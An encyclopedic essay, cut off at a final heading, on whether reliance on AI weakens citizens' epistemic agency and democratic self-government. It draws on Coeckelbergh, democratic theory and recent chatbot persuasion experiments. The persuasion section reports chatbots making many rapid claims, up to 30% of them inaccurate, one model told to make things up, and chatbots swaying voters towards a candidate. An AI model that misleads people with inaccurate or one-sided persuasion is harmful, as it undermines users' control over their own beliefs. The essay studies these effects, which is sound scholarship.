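# AI, citizens' epistemic agency and democratic self-government

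## What epistemic agency is and whether democracy needs it

Epistemic agency is the control a person has over forming, examining and revising their own beliefs. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief, and in recent years it has also been used in debates about artificial intelligence and democracy. Citizens now learn much about politics through search engines, social media feeds and chatbots, and some philosophers worry that these systems partly take over the process of forming political opinions. Others expect the same technology to inform citizens better and draw more of them into public debate.

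The worry has its best-known statement in the work of a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. Mark Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argued that AI can weaken citizens' epistemic agency and, through it, their political agency: their capacity to take part in governing, by voting, arguing or contesting, on the basis of their own political beliefs. He wrote mainly about machine learning on social media. Widened to cover chatbots and other AI tools, the reasoning runs like this:

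1. Self-government requires political agency.
2. Political agency requires epistemic agency.
3. Reliance on AI reduces epistemic agency.
4. So reliance on AI undermines self-government.

The argument has a gap. Premise 2 could be true because democracy needs citizens to have some minimum of epistemic agency, and premise 3 could be true because AI slightly reduces the agency of people who have plenty. Similarly, people need blood to live but can usually donate some safely. The conclusion follows only if the loss takes citizens below the minimum that democracy needs, so whether it follows depends partly on how high that minimum is.

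### Control without belief at will

People don't control their beliefs the way they control their arms. The philosopher William Alston made this point in 1988 by imagining that someone offers you $500 million to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony (reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, 2024). You could say it or act as if it were true, but you could not believe it.

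Bernard Williams thought the obstacle to believing at will lay in the concept of belief. To believe something is to take it to be true. If people could believe at will, they could believe a thing whether or not it was true, and know that they were doing so, which looks incoherent. Barbara Winters objected that someone might have this power without knowing it. She defended the more modest claim that nobody can hold a belief while also thinking that it has no connection with the truth of the matter. A minority of philosophers still defend some choice where the evidence is balanced. Blake Roeber imagines a person walking towards a blurred road sign. At some point, the evidence supports believing that the sign reads "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgment, and Roeber thinks the walker can then choose between the two. This view matters here because the evidence on many political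 questions is about as unclear. But even Roeber's walker can't choose a belief just because it would be pleasant to hold.

Hardly anyone disputes that people still have indirect control over their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency lists doing research, evaluating the evidence and considering opposing opinions as ways to exercise it. A citizen can change newspapers, ask what would count against a favourite policy, or go back to a question settled years ago. Some of this influence is accidental. For example, a person who starts spending time with relatives who have different politics may change their own views without meaning to.

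Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to count as agency. Mona Simion describes a sceptical camp, which holds that agency requires the ability to believe at will, and an optimistic camp, which holds that it is enough for a person's beliefs to respond to evidence. The sceptics' standard is useless for the argument about democracy, because premise 2 would then make self-government impossible for human beings, with or without AI. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) takes a position he calls "medium voluntarist", on which what people believe, and how far they can change it, depends partly on what they want and partly on their surroundings. On this view, epistemic agency comes in degrees, and people's surroundings can increase or reduce it.

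### Truth, freedom and thinking alone

Two voters, Ruth and Owen, face a referendum on closing a dam. Ruth grew up under a regime that drilled its slogans into every schoolchild. One slogan was that the dam is unsafe, which happens to be true, and Ruth votes to close it. If the regime had reversed the slogan in time, she would have voted the other way with the same conviction. Owen reads the engineers' report and the best reply to it, changes his mind once, and votes to keep the dam open. He is wrong, because the engineers made a mistake that no lay reader could have caught.

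Ruth has next to no epistemic agency even though her belief is true, while Owen has epistemic agency but a false belief. Agency and true belief are therefore different things, though they can be expected to go together over time, because Owen will reconsider when the error comes out and Ruth will wait for the ministry. Coeckelbergh uses brainwashing to motivate premise 2, arguing that people whose beliefs a regime controls lack political agency too, even when they vote. Ruth's ballot passes on the ministry's choice, whereas Owen makes his own choice, even if it is mistaken. This argument seems right, and it is the main support for premise 2. It shows that democracy needs some epistemic agency but leaves open how much.

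Epistemic agency also differs from freedom from interference. Coeckelbergh borrows a case from the epistemologist Patrick Bondy in which Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and came to share their belief, later learns that there is no scientific evidence for it. Nobody forbids her to drop the belief, so she has what Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, the absence of constraint. But if nearly everything she reads and hears repeats the belief, she has less control over it, because dropping it takes effort that keeping it does not. Every upbringing makes some beliefs harder to drop than others, though, so if this difficulty counts as lost agency, everybody has lost some, and the interesting claims will be about how much.

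Epistemic autonomy, in one common sense, is a different requirement. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* presents Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's account, on which autonomous people conduct their own inquiries and do not simply rely on the word of others. Taken strictly, that would disqualify Owen, who can't inspect a dam. But he had reasons for trusting engineers, heard their critics and could have withdrawn his trust. Language, ideas and information all reach us through other people, which is why Cardiff University's *The Myth of Intellectual Individualism* separates thinking for yourself from thinking by yourself. So relying on a source, human or artificial, is not in itself a loss of epistemic agency, though deferring to it, by adopting its verdict instead of weighing the reasons yourself, may be.

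### How much each theory of democracy needs

Coeckelbergh divides conceptions of democracy into thin ones, in which citizens' main role is to vote every four or five years, and thick ones, in which they take part directly. He thinks all of them presuppose that citizens have some control over their political beliefs.

Pure proceduralists, who hold that a decision's legitimacy depends solely on the fairness of the procedure, have the best grounds for disagreeing. On their view, an equal vote is enough. The philosopher Michael Hannon (2020), in *Why no vote is deplorable*, described the very idea of a duty to vote rationally as undemocratic. Hannon and Woodard (2025), in *Political Epistemology*, illustrate the appeal of proceduralism with two invented societies. In Dumbocracy, everyone has an equal say, but the citizens are so ignorant that when they want less crime they vote for policies that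 produce more. In Intellitopia, wise and benevolent rulers decide everything well and nobody votes. People who would rather live in Dumbocracy probably value democratic procedures independently of their results.

The citizens of Dumbocracy may at least have formed their mistaken beliefs themselves. Consider a third society with the same equal ballots and honest count, but where one ministry determines what every citizen believes and so wins every vote. Anyone who chose Dumbocracy because its people govern themselves has no reason to choose the third society. A strict proceduralist can reply that only equality matters. But a coin toss also treats everyone equally, and Miguel Egler remarks in *Striking a Balance* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), that coin tosses are hardly an adequate way to choose public policy. We expect the procedure to have some tendency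 towards correct decisions.

Michele Giavazzi answers the proceduralist without mentioning outcomes. In *Citizens' Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), also on the Blog of the APA, Giavazzi treats voting as something citizens do together. On this view, each ballot is one person's answer to the shared question of what we should do, and people who answer a question on which others depend owe them a belief with some justification. Giavazzi also suggests that states might make the right to vote conditional on periodic political training. Many democrats will reject that proposal, and premise 2 gives them no reason to accept it, because the premise concerns what makes a vote the voter's own. One can accept premise 2 and conclude that everyone should get better schooling and better news, without restricting the right to vote.

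A thin theory of democracy requires only minimal epistemic agency from voters. No one else may determine their beliefs, more than one political voice must reach them, and they must be able to change sides.

Deliberative democrats set it much higher. They hold that collective decisions are legitimate when they result from reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. Jürgen Habermas expects participants to exercise communicative rationality, which means trying to reach an understanding by giving reasons and yielding only to better ones. Joshua Cohen asks citizens to defend their proposals with reasons that others, as equals, could accept. A citizen who cannot say why they hold a view, or cannot revise it when the other side has the better case, is not deliberating, so premise 2 is close to true by definition on this account.

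Chantal Mouffe doubts that such exchange ends in agreement. On her agonistic view, democracy depends on open conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for a position. Citizens need convictions of their own and opponents they can hear, but they need not be open to persuasion. A stubborn partisan can meet this standard, but Ruth cannot.

Epistemic democrats want democratic procedures to get things right more often than not. David Estlund rejects rule by experts but expects public discussion to do better than chance. Hélène Landemore rests her case on the range of perspectives that many people bring to a problem, and has proposed a large assembly of randomly selected citizens, an arrangement that would put most of the work of learning and arguing on whoever is serving at the time. A classic piece of mathematics in this tradition is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.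 Let an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, each independently picking the right one with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

As *n* grows, P goes to 1 if *p* is above one half and to 0 if it is below. With *p* = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if all 1,001 copy one source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on voters judging independently. Citizens who choose and check their own sources can make their judgments independent, but a thousand Ruths, each with a separate and fairly reliable indoctrinator, would satisfy the theorem just as well. A purely outcome-based defence of democracy therefore needs epistemic agency only as a means, and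 premise 2 would no longer matter to it if something else delivered accurate and varied judgments.

### Voters who never had much of it

This account may be too idealistic about voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the American political scientists Achen and Bartels argue that even well-informed and engaged citizens mostly choose parties by social identity and partisan loyalty, then adjust their policy views and perceptions of fact to match. In a sentence quoted in the Boston Review, they trace voting to "social identities, group attachments, and myopic retrospections", the last of which means judging a government by whatever happened recently. If voters in democracies have always behaved this way, political agency does not seem to require epistemic agency.

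Achen and Bartels conclude that voters do not control the course of public policy, even indirectly. Their findings are not a counterexample to premise 2, which would lead one to expect that citizens with little control over their political beliefs also have little control over policy. Their evidence is a stronger objection to the claim that AI threatens self-government, because if there was never much self-government, AI has less of it to undermine.

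Following a party can also be a way of exercising indirect control. Someone who has watched a party for years, takes its line on trade because its record there is good, and would leave if that record turned bad has chosen a source and kept the power to drop it. Voters who would follow the party whatever it did lack this control. The finding that loyalty distorts even perceptions of fact suggests that many voters are closer to this unconditional loyalty.

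Some political scientists defend cue-following because it leads people to vote as they would if they knew more. Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), in *Political Knowledge*, tests this by modelling how survey respondents' preferences vary with their demographic traits and their scores on a short political quiz, then estimating what those preferences would be if everyone had the maximum score. On British data, estimated support for Remain in the 2016 referendum on EU membership rises by 4.3 percentage points. Scott Althaus, using the same approach on American opinion surveys, found an average shift of 6.5 points per question. Cues are therefore an imperfect substitute for knowledge, assuming that high scorers don't differ from everyone else in ways the surveys missed. But the quiz measures knowledge rather than epistemic agency, so Ruth might still get full marks.

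The same distinction helps with a more awkward finding. Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, points out that the most knowledgeable citizens tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisanship tends to corrupt political thinking. In one of the studies behind this, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argue that knowledgeable people have more material to use against unwelcome arguments. If so, informing citizens could leave them less willing to revise their beliefs. This is a reason not to equate epistemic agency with being well informed, and Premise 2 doesn't equate them.

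Ahlstrom-Vij replies that dogmatism may even be useful. In a simulation, 500 agents each meet 100 pieces of information, some true and some false, each labelled with one of two parties. Less knowledgeable agents accept everything, while knowledgeable ones accept only items with their own party's label. Agents score +1 for each truth they accept and −1 for each falsehood. If 30% of the items are true and the labels are evenly distributed, the agents who accept everything end at about −40 and the dogmatists at about −20. Where most items are true, the dogmatists gain less. The argument has some merit as a defence of political knowledge, but it does little to support epistemic agency, because the labels are unrelated to truth and an agent who rejected half the items at random would do equally well.

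An opposite worry is that good epistemic agents make poor citizens. Egler has argued that the evidence on political questions may oblige a careful person to suspend judgment, and that suspending judgment may mean staying out of politics. Egler proposes treating democracy as a joint inquiry in which, as in science, participants weigh the pursuit of truth against moral and practical demands. Voters facing an election date, like climate scientists facing an urgent problem, can let urgency affect how much evidence is enough. Egler has only sketched the idea, but it suits premise 2 better than a demand for as much reflection as possible. Citizens need enough control to hold a political belief as their own and to give it up when the reasons for it fail. An AI system that left them this much control could still make them worse deliberators, but their votes would be no less their own.

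## Coeckelbergh's argument that AI weakens citizens' epistemic agency

Premise 3, that reliance on AI reduces epistemic agency, is mostly an empirical claim. In the 2022 paper, Coeckelbergh described four ways this could happen. Fakes could destroy people's trust in what they see. Campaigns could use AI to target and manipulate voters. Recommender algorithms could cut people off from opposing views, and easily available statistics could crowd out knowledge of causes.

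The paper came out about a week before ChatGPT and deals with social media and search engines. Coeckelbergh argues that AI threatens democracy "if and in so far" as it has these effects. He also grants that AI may do democracy some good, but leaves that aside. So he doesn't try to show that citizens have, on balance, lost control over their beliefs. There is much more evidence on this question now than in 2022, and it supports some of the four routes better than others.

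### Fakes and self-doubt

In 2019, an altered video appeared to show Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, stammering drunkenly through a news conference. Journalists soon debunked it, but it got millions of views. Some viewers believed it, but Coeckelbergh is more interested in the harm to people who know that such videos exist. He argues that they stop trusting others and then their own eyes.

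Coeckelbergh calls the resulting feeling "epistemic shame", after Günther Anders's "Promethean shame", the embarrassment of imperfect humans before their better-made machines. When one person lies to another, the victim has the same abilities as the liar and may see through the lie. This becomes less likely when machines are better than people at both making and detecting fakes. Coeckelbergh expects people who have lost faith in their own judgment to defer to whoever owns the detection tools, and he expects those owners to claim a right to govern, like Plato's philosopher-kings. He adds that the shame is partly misplaced, because the deceiver is always a person using AI, whom other people can expose and resist.

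The inference from who can detect fakes to who should govern is weak. We rely on chemists to tell us whether water is safe to drink, but we don't conclude that they should run the country. Some distrust is also healthy. Where fakes are common, someone who waits for a second source before believing a video is exercising epistemic agency. The worse danger may be that people dismiss genuine evidence. Coeckelbergh mentions reports that the authorities in Myanmar disputed whether evidence of human rights violations was real.

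Coeckelbergh conceded in 2022 that deepfakes had so far had little political impact and that citizens might still be confident of spotting misinformation. That confidence may be the bigger problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss British policy with AI systems or human persuaders, then checked the persuaders' claims. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). They didn't notice that their judgment had failed, so they weren't ashamed of it. The study used text conversations rather than videos, so it counts against Coeckelbergh's prediction without refuting it.

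### Feeds and bubbles

An epistemic bubble is a social setting in which relevant voices are missing, whether or not anyone meant to exclude them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes it from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. Someone who gets all their political news from like-minded Facebook friends is in a bubble. Villages and partisan television produced bubbles long before AI, but Coeckelbergh thinks recommender algorithms make more effective ones, fitted to each user's profile.

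Coeckelbergh has two complaints about filter bubbles. The first is that an algorithm, and perhaps the people behind it, selects what the reader sees. The second is that a reader who never meets opposing views has little occasion to reconsider their own. The second complaint is more serious, but it applies only if such bubbles exist, and Coeckelbergh knew of research suggesting that people interested in politics use varied media. He replied that bubbles are bad for democracy in so far as they occur, which is true but doesn't establish how large the problem is.

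Echo chambers are probably less of a problem than many people think. Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, reviewed the social science and concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than commonly assumed. They found no support for the idea that personalising algorithms shut users into "filter bubbles". Researchers still disagree, and Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined whether this is because studies define and measure echo chambers differently.

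A feed can change opinions without creating a bubble, though. For Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, nearly 5,000 American users of X spent about seven weeks of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, a switch to the algorithm made them:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
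- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably

Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. This feed moved average opinion in one direction, whereas personalized bubbles should drive the two sides apart.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches an earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues found that this was likely because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Users were free to unfollow these accounts, so they hadn't lost control of their beliefs. But the algorithmic feed was X's default, 76% of the participants were already using it when the study began, and returning to the chronological feed didn't undo its influence. This supports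 Coeckelbergh's complaint about who selects what users see, and suggests a modest loss of agency.

### Claire, correlations and nudges

Coeckelbergh adds AI to the story of Claire, who was raised among white supremacists and later learned that science doesn't support their creed. An AI system shows her a true statistic that white people in her society tend to be more successful. The statistic fits what her family taught her, though it doesn't show that skin colour makes anyone superior, and recommender algorithms will probably send her more like it. Coeckelbergh suspects that it will help keep her from giving up the belief. Of the four ways he describes AI weakening epistemic agency, this is the most original, because it works even when all the information is true.

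In his 2025 paper on belief revision, Coeckelbergh made Claire's struggle more explicit. She now wants to give up the belief but finds it hard, partly because doing so may change the story she tells about who she is. Coeckelbergh worries that AI encourages "epistemic laziness". He builds on Michael Lynch's account of "Google-knowing", in which people settle for quick search results and stop reasoning about how the facts connect. He also suggests that Claire would find it easier to change if she let the moral belief that racism is wrong influence her thinking.

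Coeckelbergh compares this to nudging, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for steering people's choices without forbidding any option. A supermarket that puts snacks by the checkout sells more of them, though customers are still free not to buy them. Similarly, Claire's surroundings influence her in ways she may not notice, and Coeckelbergh thinks this compromises her autonomy.

The problem with the comparison is that a shop has to put something by the checkout, and a search engine has to rank something first. If all steering reduced agency, no arrangement could respect it. A better test is whether people can notice the steering and easily undo it. Claire may do badly on this test because she can't see what the ranking left out. The X users could see which feed they were on, but undoing its effects took more than changing the setting.

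The argument about statistics also combines two different problems. Claire reads a correlation and draws a bad inference from it. In Coeckelbergh's other example, someone searches for information about COVID-19 and lands on conspiracy theories, because people who search for the topic often believe them. That person never sees the correlation, which the algorithm uses to choose pages, so this example repeats the complaint about selection. Statistics also don't conflict with causal knowledge. Statistics from trials are largely how we know that vaccines work. Claire would benefit from more statistics, such as a comparison of black and white people from equally wealthy families.

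Chatbots weaken this route further. Claire can now ask one why white people in her society are more successful and within seconds get an answer about discrimination, inherited wealth and schooling. Coeckelbergh expected correlations to prevail over causal explanations because correlations were easy to find and causes took work, but chatbots make both easy to find. His worry about laziness still applies, because Claire might accept the causal explanation with as little thought as she gave the statistic. Someone could also build a chatbot that supplies false causes just as fast.

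### What language models add

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, extended the argument to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots. He describes five overlapping risks:

- Hallucination and misinformation: an LLM produces false statements, either by accident or because someone uses it to mislead.
- Post-truth uncertainty: so much false material circulates that people can no longer tell what is true.
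- Bubbles and relativism: people hear only their own group's views, and may decide that every group has its own truth.
- Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for truth: LLMs produce convincing text whether or not it is true, and people may stop caring too.
- Epistemic anachronism, which Coeckelbergh also calls "epistemic incest": LLMs learn from old texts and increasingly from their own output, so what they say may be true but out of date.

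Hallucination has the most direct connection with agency. Coeckelbergh argues that a chatbot makes its output appear true, which encourages users to accept it without checking. But accepting it unchecked would reduce their agency just as much if the output were true.

The charge that LLMs produce bullshit seems overstated. Coeckelbergh writes that LLMs do not aim to produce the truth, but he also notes that developers try to prevent false output. In a large set of experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, even though the models' task was to persuade. They rated the claims using an LLM with web search, whose ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). A model that can search the web also isn't limited to old training data.

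The stronger part of the anachronism worry is about what people never write down. Coeckelbergh follows John Wihbey in arguing that LLMs may miss citizens' new preferences, intuitions and gut feelings. That could leave politicians out of touch with voters, but it doesn't by itself give voters less control over their own beliefs.

### Manipulation and the persuasion experiments

Coeckelbergh's main example of manipulation is Cambridge Analytica, the firm whose Facebook data helped the 2016 Trump campaign target voters by personality type. The campaign used AI to sort voters and to test thousands of variations of an ad. Coeckelbergh assumes that such micro-targeting works, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars agree it is persuasive. Recent experiments with LLMs give this view less support. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of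 political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than one.

In one study, chatbots instructed to win participants over to a political statement were persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In a separate study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

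| Experiments | Participants | Immediate shift, in points out of 100 | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults, 707 issues | 9.4 on average | 36–42% after one month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 US citizens | 2–3 | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, people who returned | 2,782 people from the UK policy studies | 12.9 | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

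In the 2025 experiments, chatbots told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than either approach. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Chatbots also made more errors when they made more claims. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature turned on would shift opinions by about 16 points, with roughly 30% of its claims inaccurate. In Lin's experiments, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning candidates.

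When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. But the 2026 experiments found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, so the errors didn't make the chatbots much less persuasive either.

### Is being persuaded a loss of agency?

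People exercise epistemic agency when they change their minds because someone gave them a good reason. Deliberative democrats want more of this, although, as Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, their ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A nine-point shift after a conversation full of facts therefore doesn't show that anyone has lost control, any more than it would after reading a good newspaper. If chatbots persuade with arguments rather than personality profiles, that is more encouraging than the Cambridge Analytica story would suggest, because people can examine arguments.

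It is less clear whether they do examine them. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds if the conversations lasted 14 minutes, as was typical in the first study. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

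They also offer three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons, though some of those reasons are false. In the third, they are responding to quantity, so a bad case with a long list of claims would persuade them as well as a good one. The data don't settle which explanation is right, and the answer to the agency question depends heavily on which one is.

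Ruth, the voter raised on a regime's slogans, would have believed the opposite if the regime had taught it. Lin's participants were a little like her, since the Harris chatbot moved people towards Harris and the Trump chatbot moved them towards Trump. But the chatbots moved them by only two or three points, whereas the regime determined Ruth's whole opinion. Any good lawyer can also sway a jury that hears only one side, which is why juries hear both. Rapid, one-sided persuasion probably does reduce people's control over a belief, but only somewhat, and they can recover it by hearing the other side and taking time to check what they were told.

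People also keep some control over which sources they listen to. In the experiment behind *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. But this defence isn't strong. In Lin's study, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside an experiment, people may not know that a chatbot favours a side.

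Most of the effect also fades, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who forget an argument haven't necessarily thought it through, and a campaign needs its effect to last only until election day. It is also unclear how many people would spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

### Who controls the persuaders

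Coeckelbergh considered the objection that AI might spread knowledge and power instead of concentrating them. He replied that people had once hoped for the same from the internet, and he cited as evidence against it Cambridge Analytica, China's alleged use of search results to promote state media on Xinjiang, and the size of companies like Google. The newer evidence is mixed. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used data from earlier conversations to make a small open-source model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. So small charities and extremists with little money can both build persuasive AI. But in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could still decide which positions their models will argue for.

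Coeckelbergh proposes remedies in education and regulation. He wants schools to teach statistics and its limits, and to give people practice in doubting and discussing their own beliefs. He wants platforms to redesign their algorithms to break up bubbles, but expects companies that profit from the present arrangement to do this only if the law makes them. He also raises the possibility of new rights, building on Mathias Risse's proposal for "epistemic rights". In the paper on LLMs, he adds independent journalism to these remedies and cites his 2024 book, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It*, for the view that regulation should make AI support democracy.

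Lessons in statistics might have helped Claire, but they would do less for someone facing 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, because even a well-educated person can't check that many. The accuracy of those claims depends mainly on the people who train and deploy the chatbot, so regulation looks more promising than education here. But rules on accuracy wouldn't be enough, since a chatbot can mislead by giving only the true facts that favour one side. Citizens would also need to know whose side it favours and have other sources to consult.

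## Relying on AI for political information and advice

Most worries about AI and citizens' beliefs concern falsehood, bias or manipulation. But if relying on AI reduces epistemic agency even when the AI is accurate and has no agenda, making it more truthful won't answer Coeckelbergh's argument that AI threatens self-government.

Imagine a third voter, Joan, in the referendum on closing the dam. Her chatbot gets the engineering and the economics right, and she could use it in three ways:

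- She asks how likely the dam is to fail, what repairs would cost and how much electricity the region would lose. Then she makes up her own mind.
- She asks how she should vote and why. The chatbot recommends closure, and she weighs its reasons along with her own, including what she knows about the farms that depend on the reservoir.
- She asks how she should vote, reads the first line of the answer and votes that way.

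If Joan asks only for facts, she probably gains agency because she has more to reason with. She has to take the chatbot's word for the risk of failure, but Owen took the engineers' word for it too. If she weighs the chatbot's recommendation, she keeps control of her belief even if she agrees, because she could have rejected it. If she adopts the recommendation without examining it, she is more like Ruth, because she would have voted the other way if the chatbot had told her to. Unlike Ruth, she picked her source and can drop it, so she keeps some indirect control. The accuracy of the recommendation affects how well she votes, but not how much control she has.

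Most people who ask AI about politics seem to want facts. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, taken about six weeks before the midterm elections. In it, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide who to vote for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages that users sent to AI systems and found that 64.7% sought information or explanation. These figures don't show how critically people treated the answers, since a person can accept facts without question or challenge a recommendation at length.

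### Replacing reasons or adding to them

There is a good argument for deferring to a better judge. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time and Joan 55%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chatbot is right about 88% of the time. If Joan sometimes overrules it on a hunch, she will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

This argument supports the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons for or against a belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) calls this view "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. They may also fail to notice when it goes wrong, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. And users who discard their own reasons have no reasons left if the AI gives a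 verdict without any.

On Lange's alternative, the AI's verdict is one more reason, and usually a weighty one. Users should defer by default, but hold back or think again if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- they have evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider

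In practice, this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because a user who finds none of these problems defers. Unlike preemptionism, though, it requires the user to keep looking for them. Lange's examples come from medicine and finance; a doctor, for instance, can look at the scan again. Joan can apply the same rule to the risk that the dam will fail, and under it she should often believe the chatbot. The rule gives her much less reason to defer on how to vote, because well-informed people nearly always disagree about that, and because she has information about her own life and priorities that the chatbot lacks.

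A deeper problem with deferring to an AI on how to vote is that the choice depends partly on value judgments. Suppose that closing the dam would cost each household $80 a year and spare a village downstream a 1-in-200 annual risk of flooding. Engineers and economists can test such estimates against experience, but experience can't show whether the village's safety is worth $80 a year per household. Even if that question has a right answer, nobody can check how often an AI has answered such questions correctly, so its track record can't justify deferring to it on them.

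A chatbot can still be accurate about values in a narrower sense, by telling Joan which option best fits her stated priorities. But she may have no settled priorities until she has argued about the dam with other people. If the chatbot also suggests the priorities, it is matching its advice to values it supplied.

Facts and values aren't fully separate either. An answer that opens with flood deaths will leave a different impression from one that opens with electricity bills, even if every figure in both is correct. So asking only for facts protects Joan's agency best if she also asks what the other side would want her to know.

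### What voters owe each other

Joan's beliefs also matter to other people, because her vote helps decide how they will live. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against "blind deference", which is accepting political decisions made by people one cannot check or hold to account. She accepts that citizens leave most decisions to their representatives, because they can criticise those representatives and vote them out. She objects to proposals to give decisions to experts or to small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and expect everyone else to go along.

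Lafont has two main arguments against blind deference. First, citizens have to obey the laws, so if they defer in this way, they may have to live under laws that they cannot endorse and have no means of contesting. She thinks this gives up the ideal of self-government. Second, she doubts that deference would work as a shortcut to better decisions. Policies need the cooperation of the people who live under them, so a government will struggle to carry out policies that are far ahead of what citizens believe. On her view, the only way to reach better decisions is to change fellow citizens' minds, which is slow.

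This doesn't fit Joan's case perfectly, because the chatbot doesn't decide the referendum and she is free to ignore its advice. But suppose most of the majority voted as she did, based only on the first line of a chatbot's answer. If the losing side asked why the dam must close, the winners could say only that an AI had recommended it. They could ask the AI for reasons afterward, but those wouldn't be the reasons they voted for closure. A deliberative democrat would consider this a serious failure even if closing the dam was the right decision, while a strict proceduralist would see no failure.

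In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota, who heads research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, argues that citizens are already used to a "paradigm of deference" in which they vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. AI fits easily into this arrangement because it makes deferring more convenient. His main example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to monitor welfare benefits, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

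The Dutch families didn't choose to rely on an algorithm, so their case is evidence about unaccountable government more than about citizens' judgment. Sorota also cites a Pew Research Center finding that is closer to Joan's case: people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI summary above its search results. They may have stopped checking, or the summary may simply have answered their question.

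Sorota also fears that civic skills will decline if citizens stop using them, and Lange has a similar worry about doctors and lawyers. Neither cites a study that measured people's political reasoning before and after a period of relying on AI, so for voters this remains a plausible guess. The nearest evidence is about whether AI can teach the skill. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested chatbots that help people fact-check claims, some of them political. One American participant examined a picture that supposedly showed that 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania, but was really of a 2020 parade in Ohio. When the chatbot asked what was visible in the image, the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic." Using the chatbot didn't always make people better at judging claims, but that doesn't show that relying on AI makes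 them worse.

### How chatbots differ from parties and newspapers

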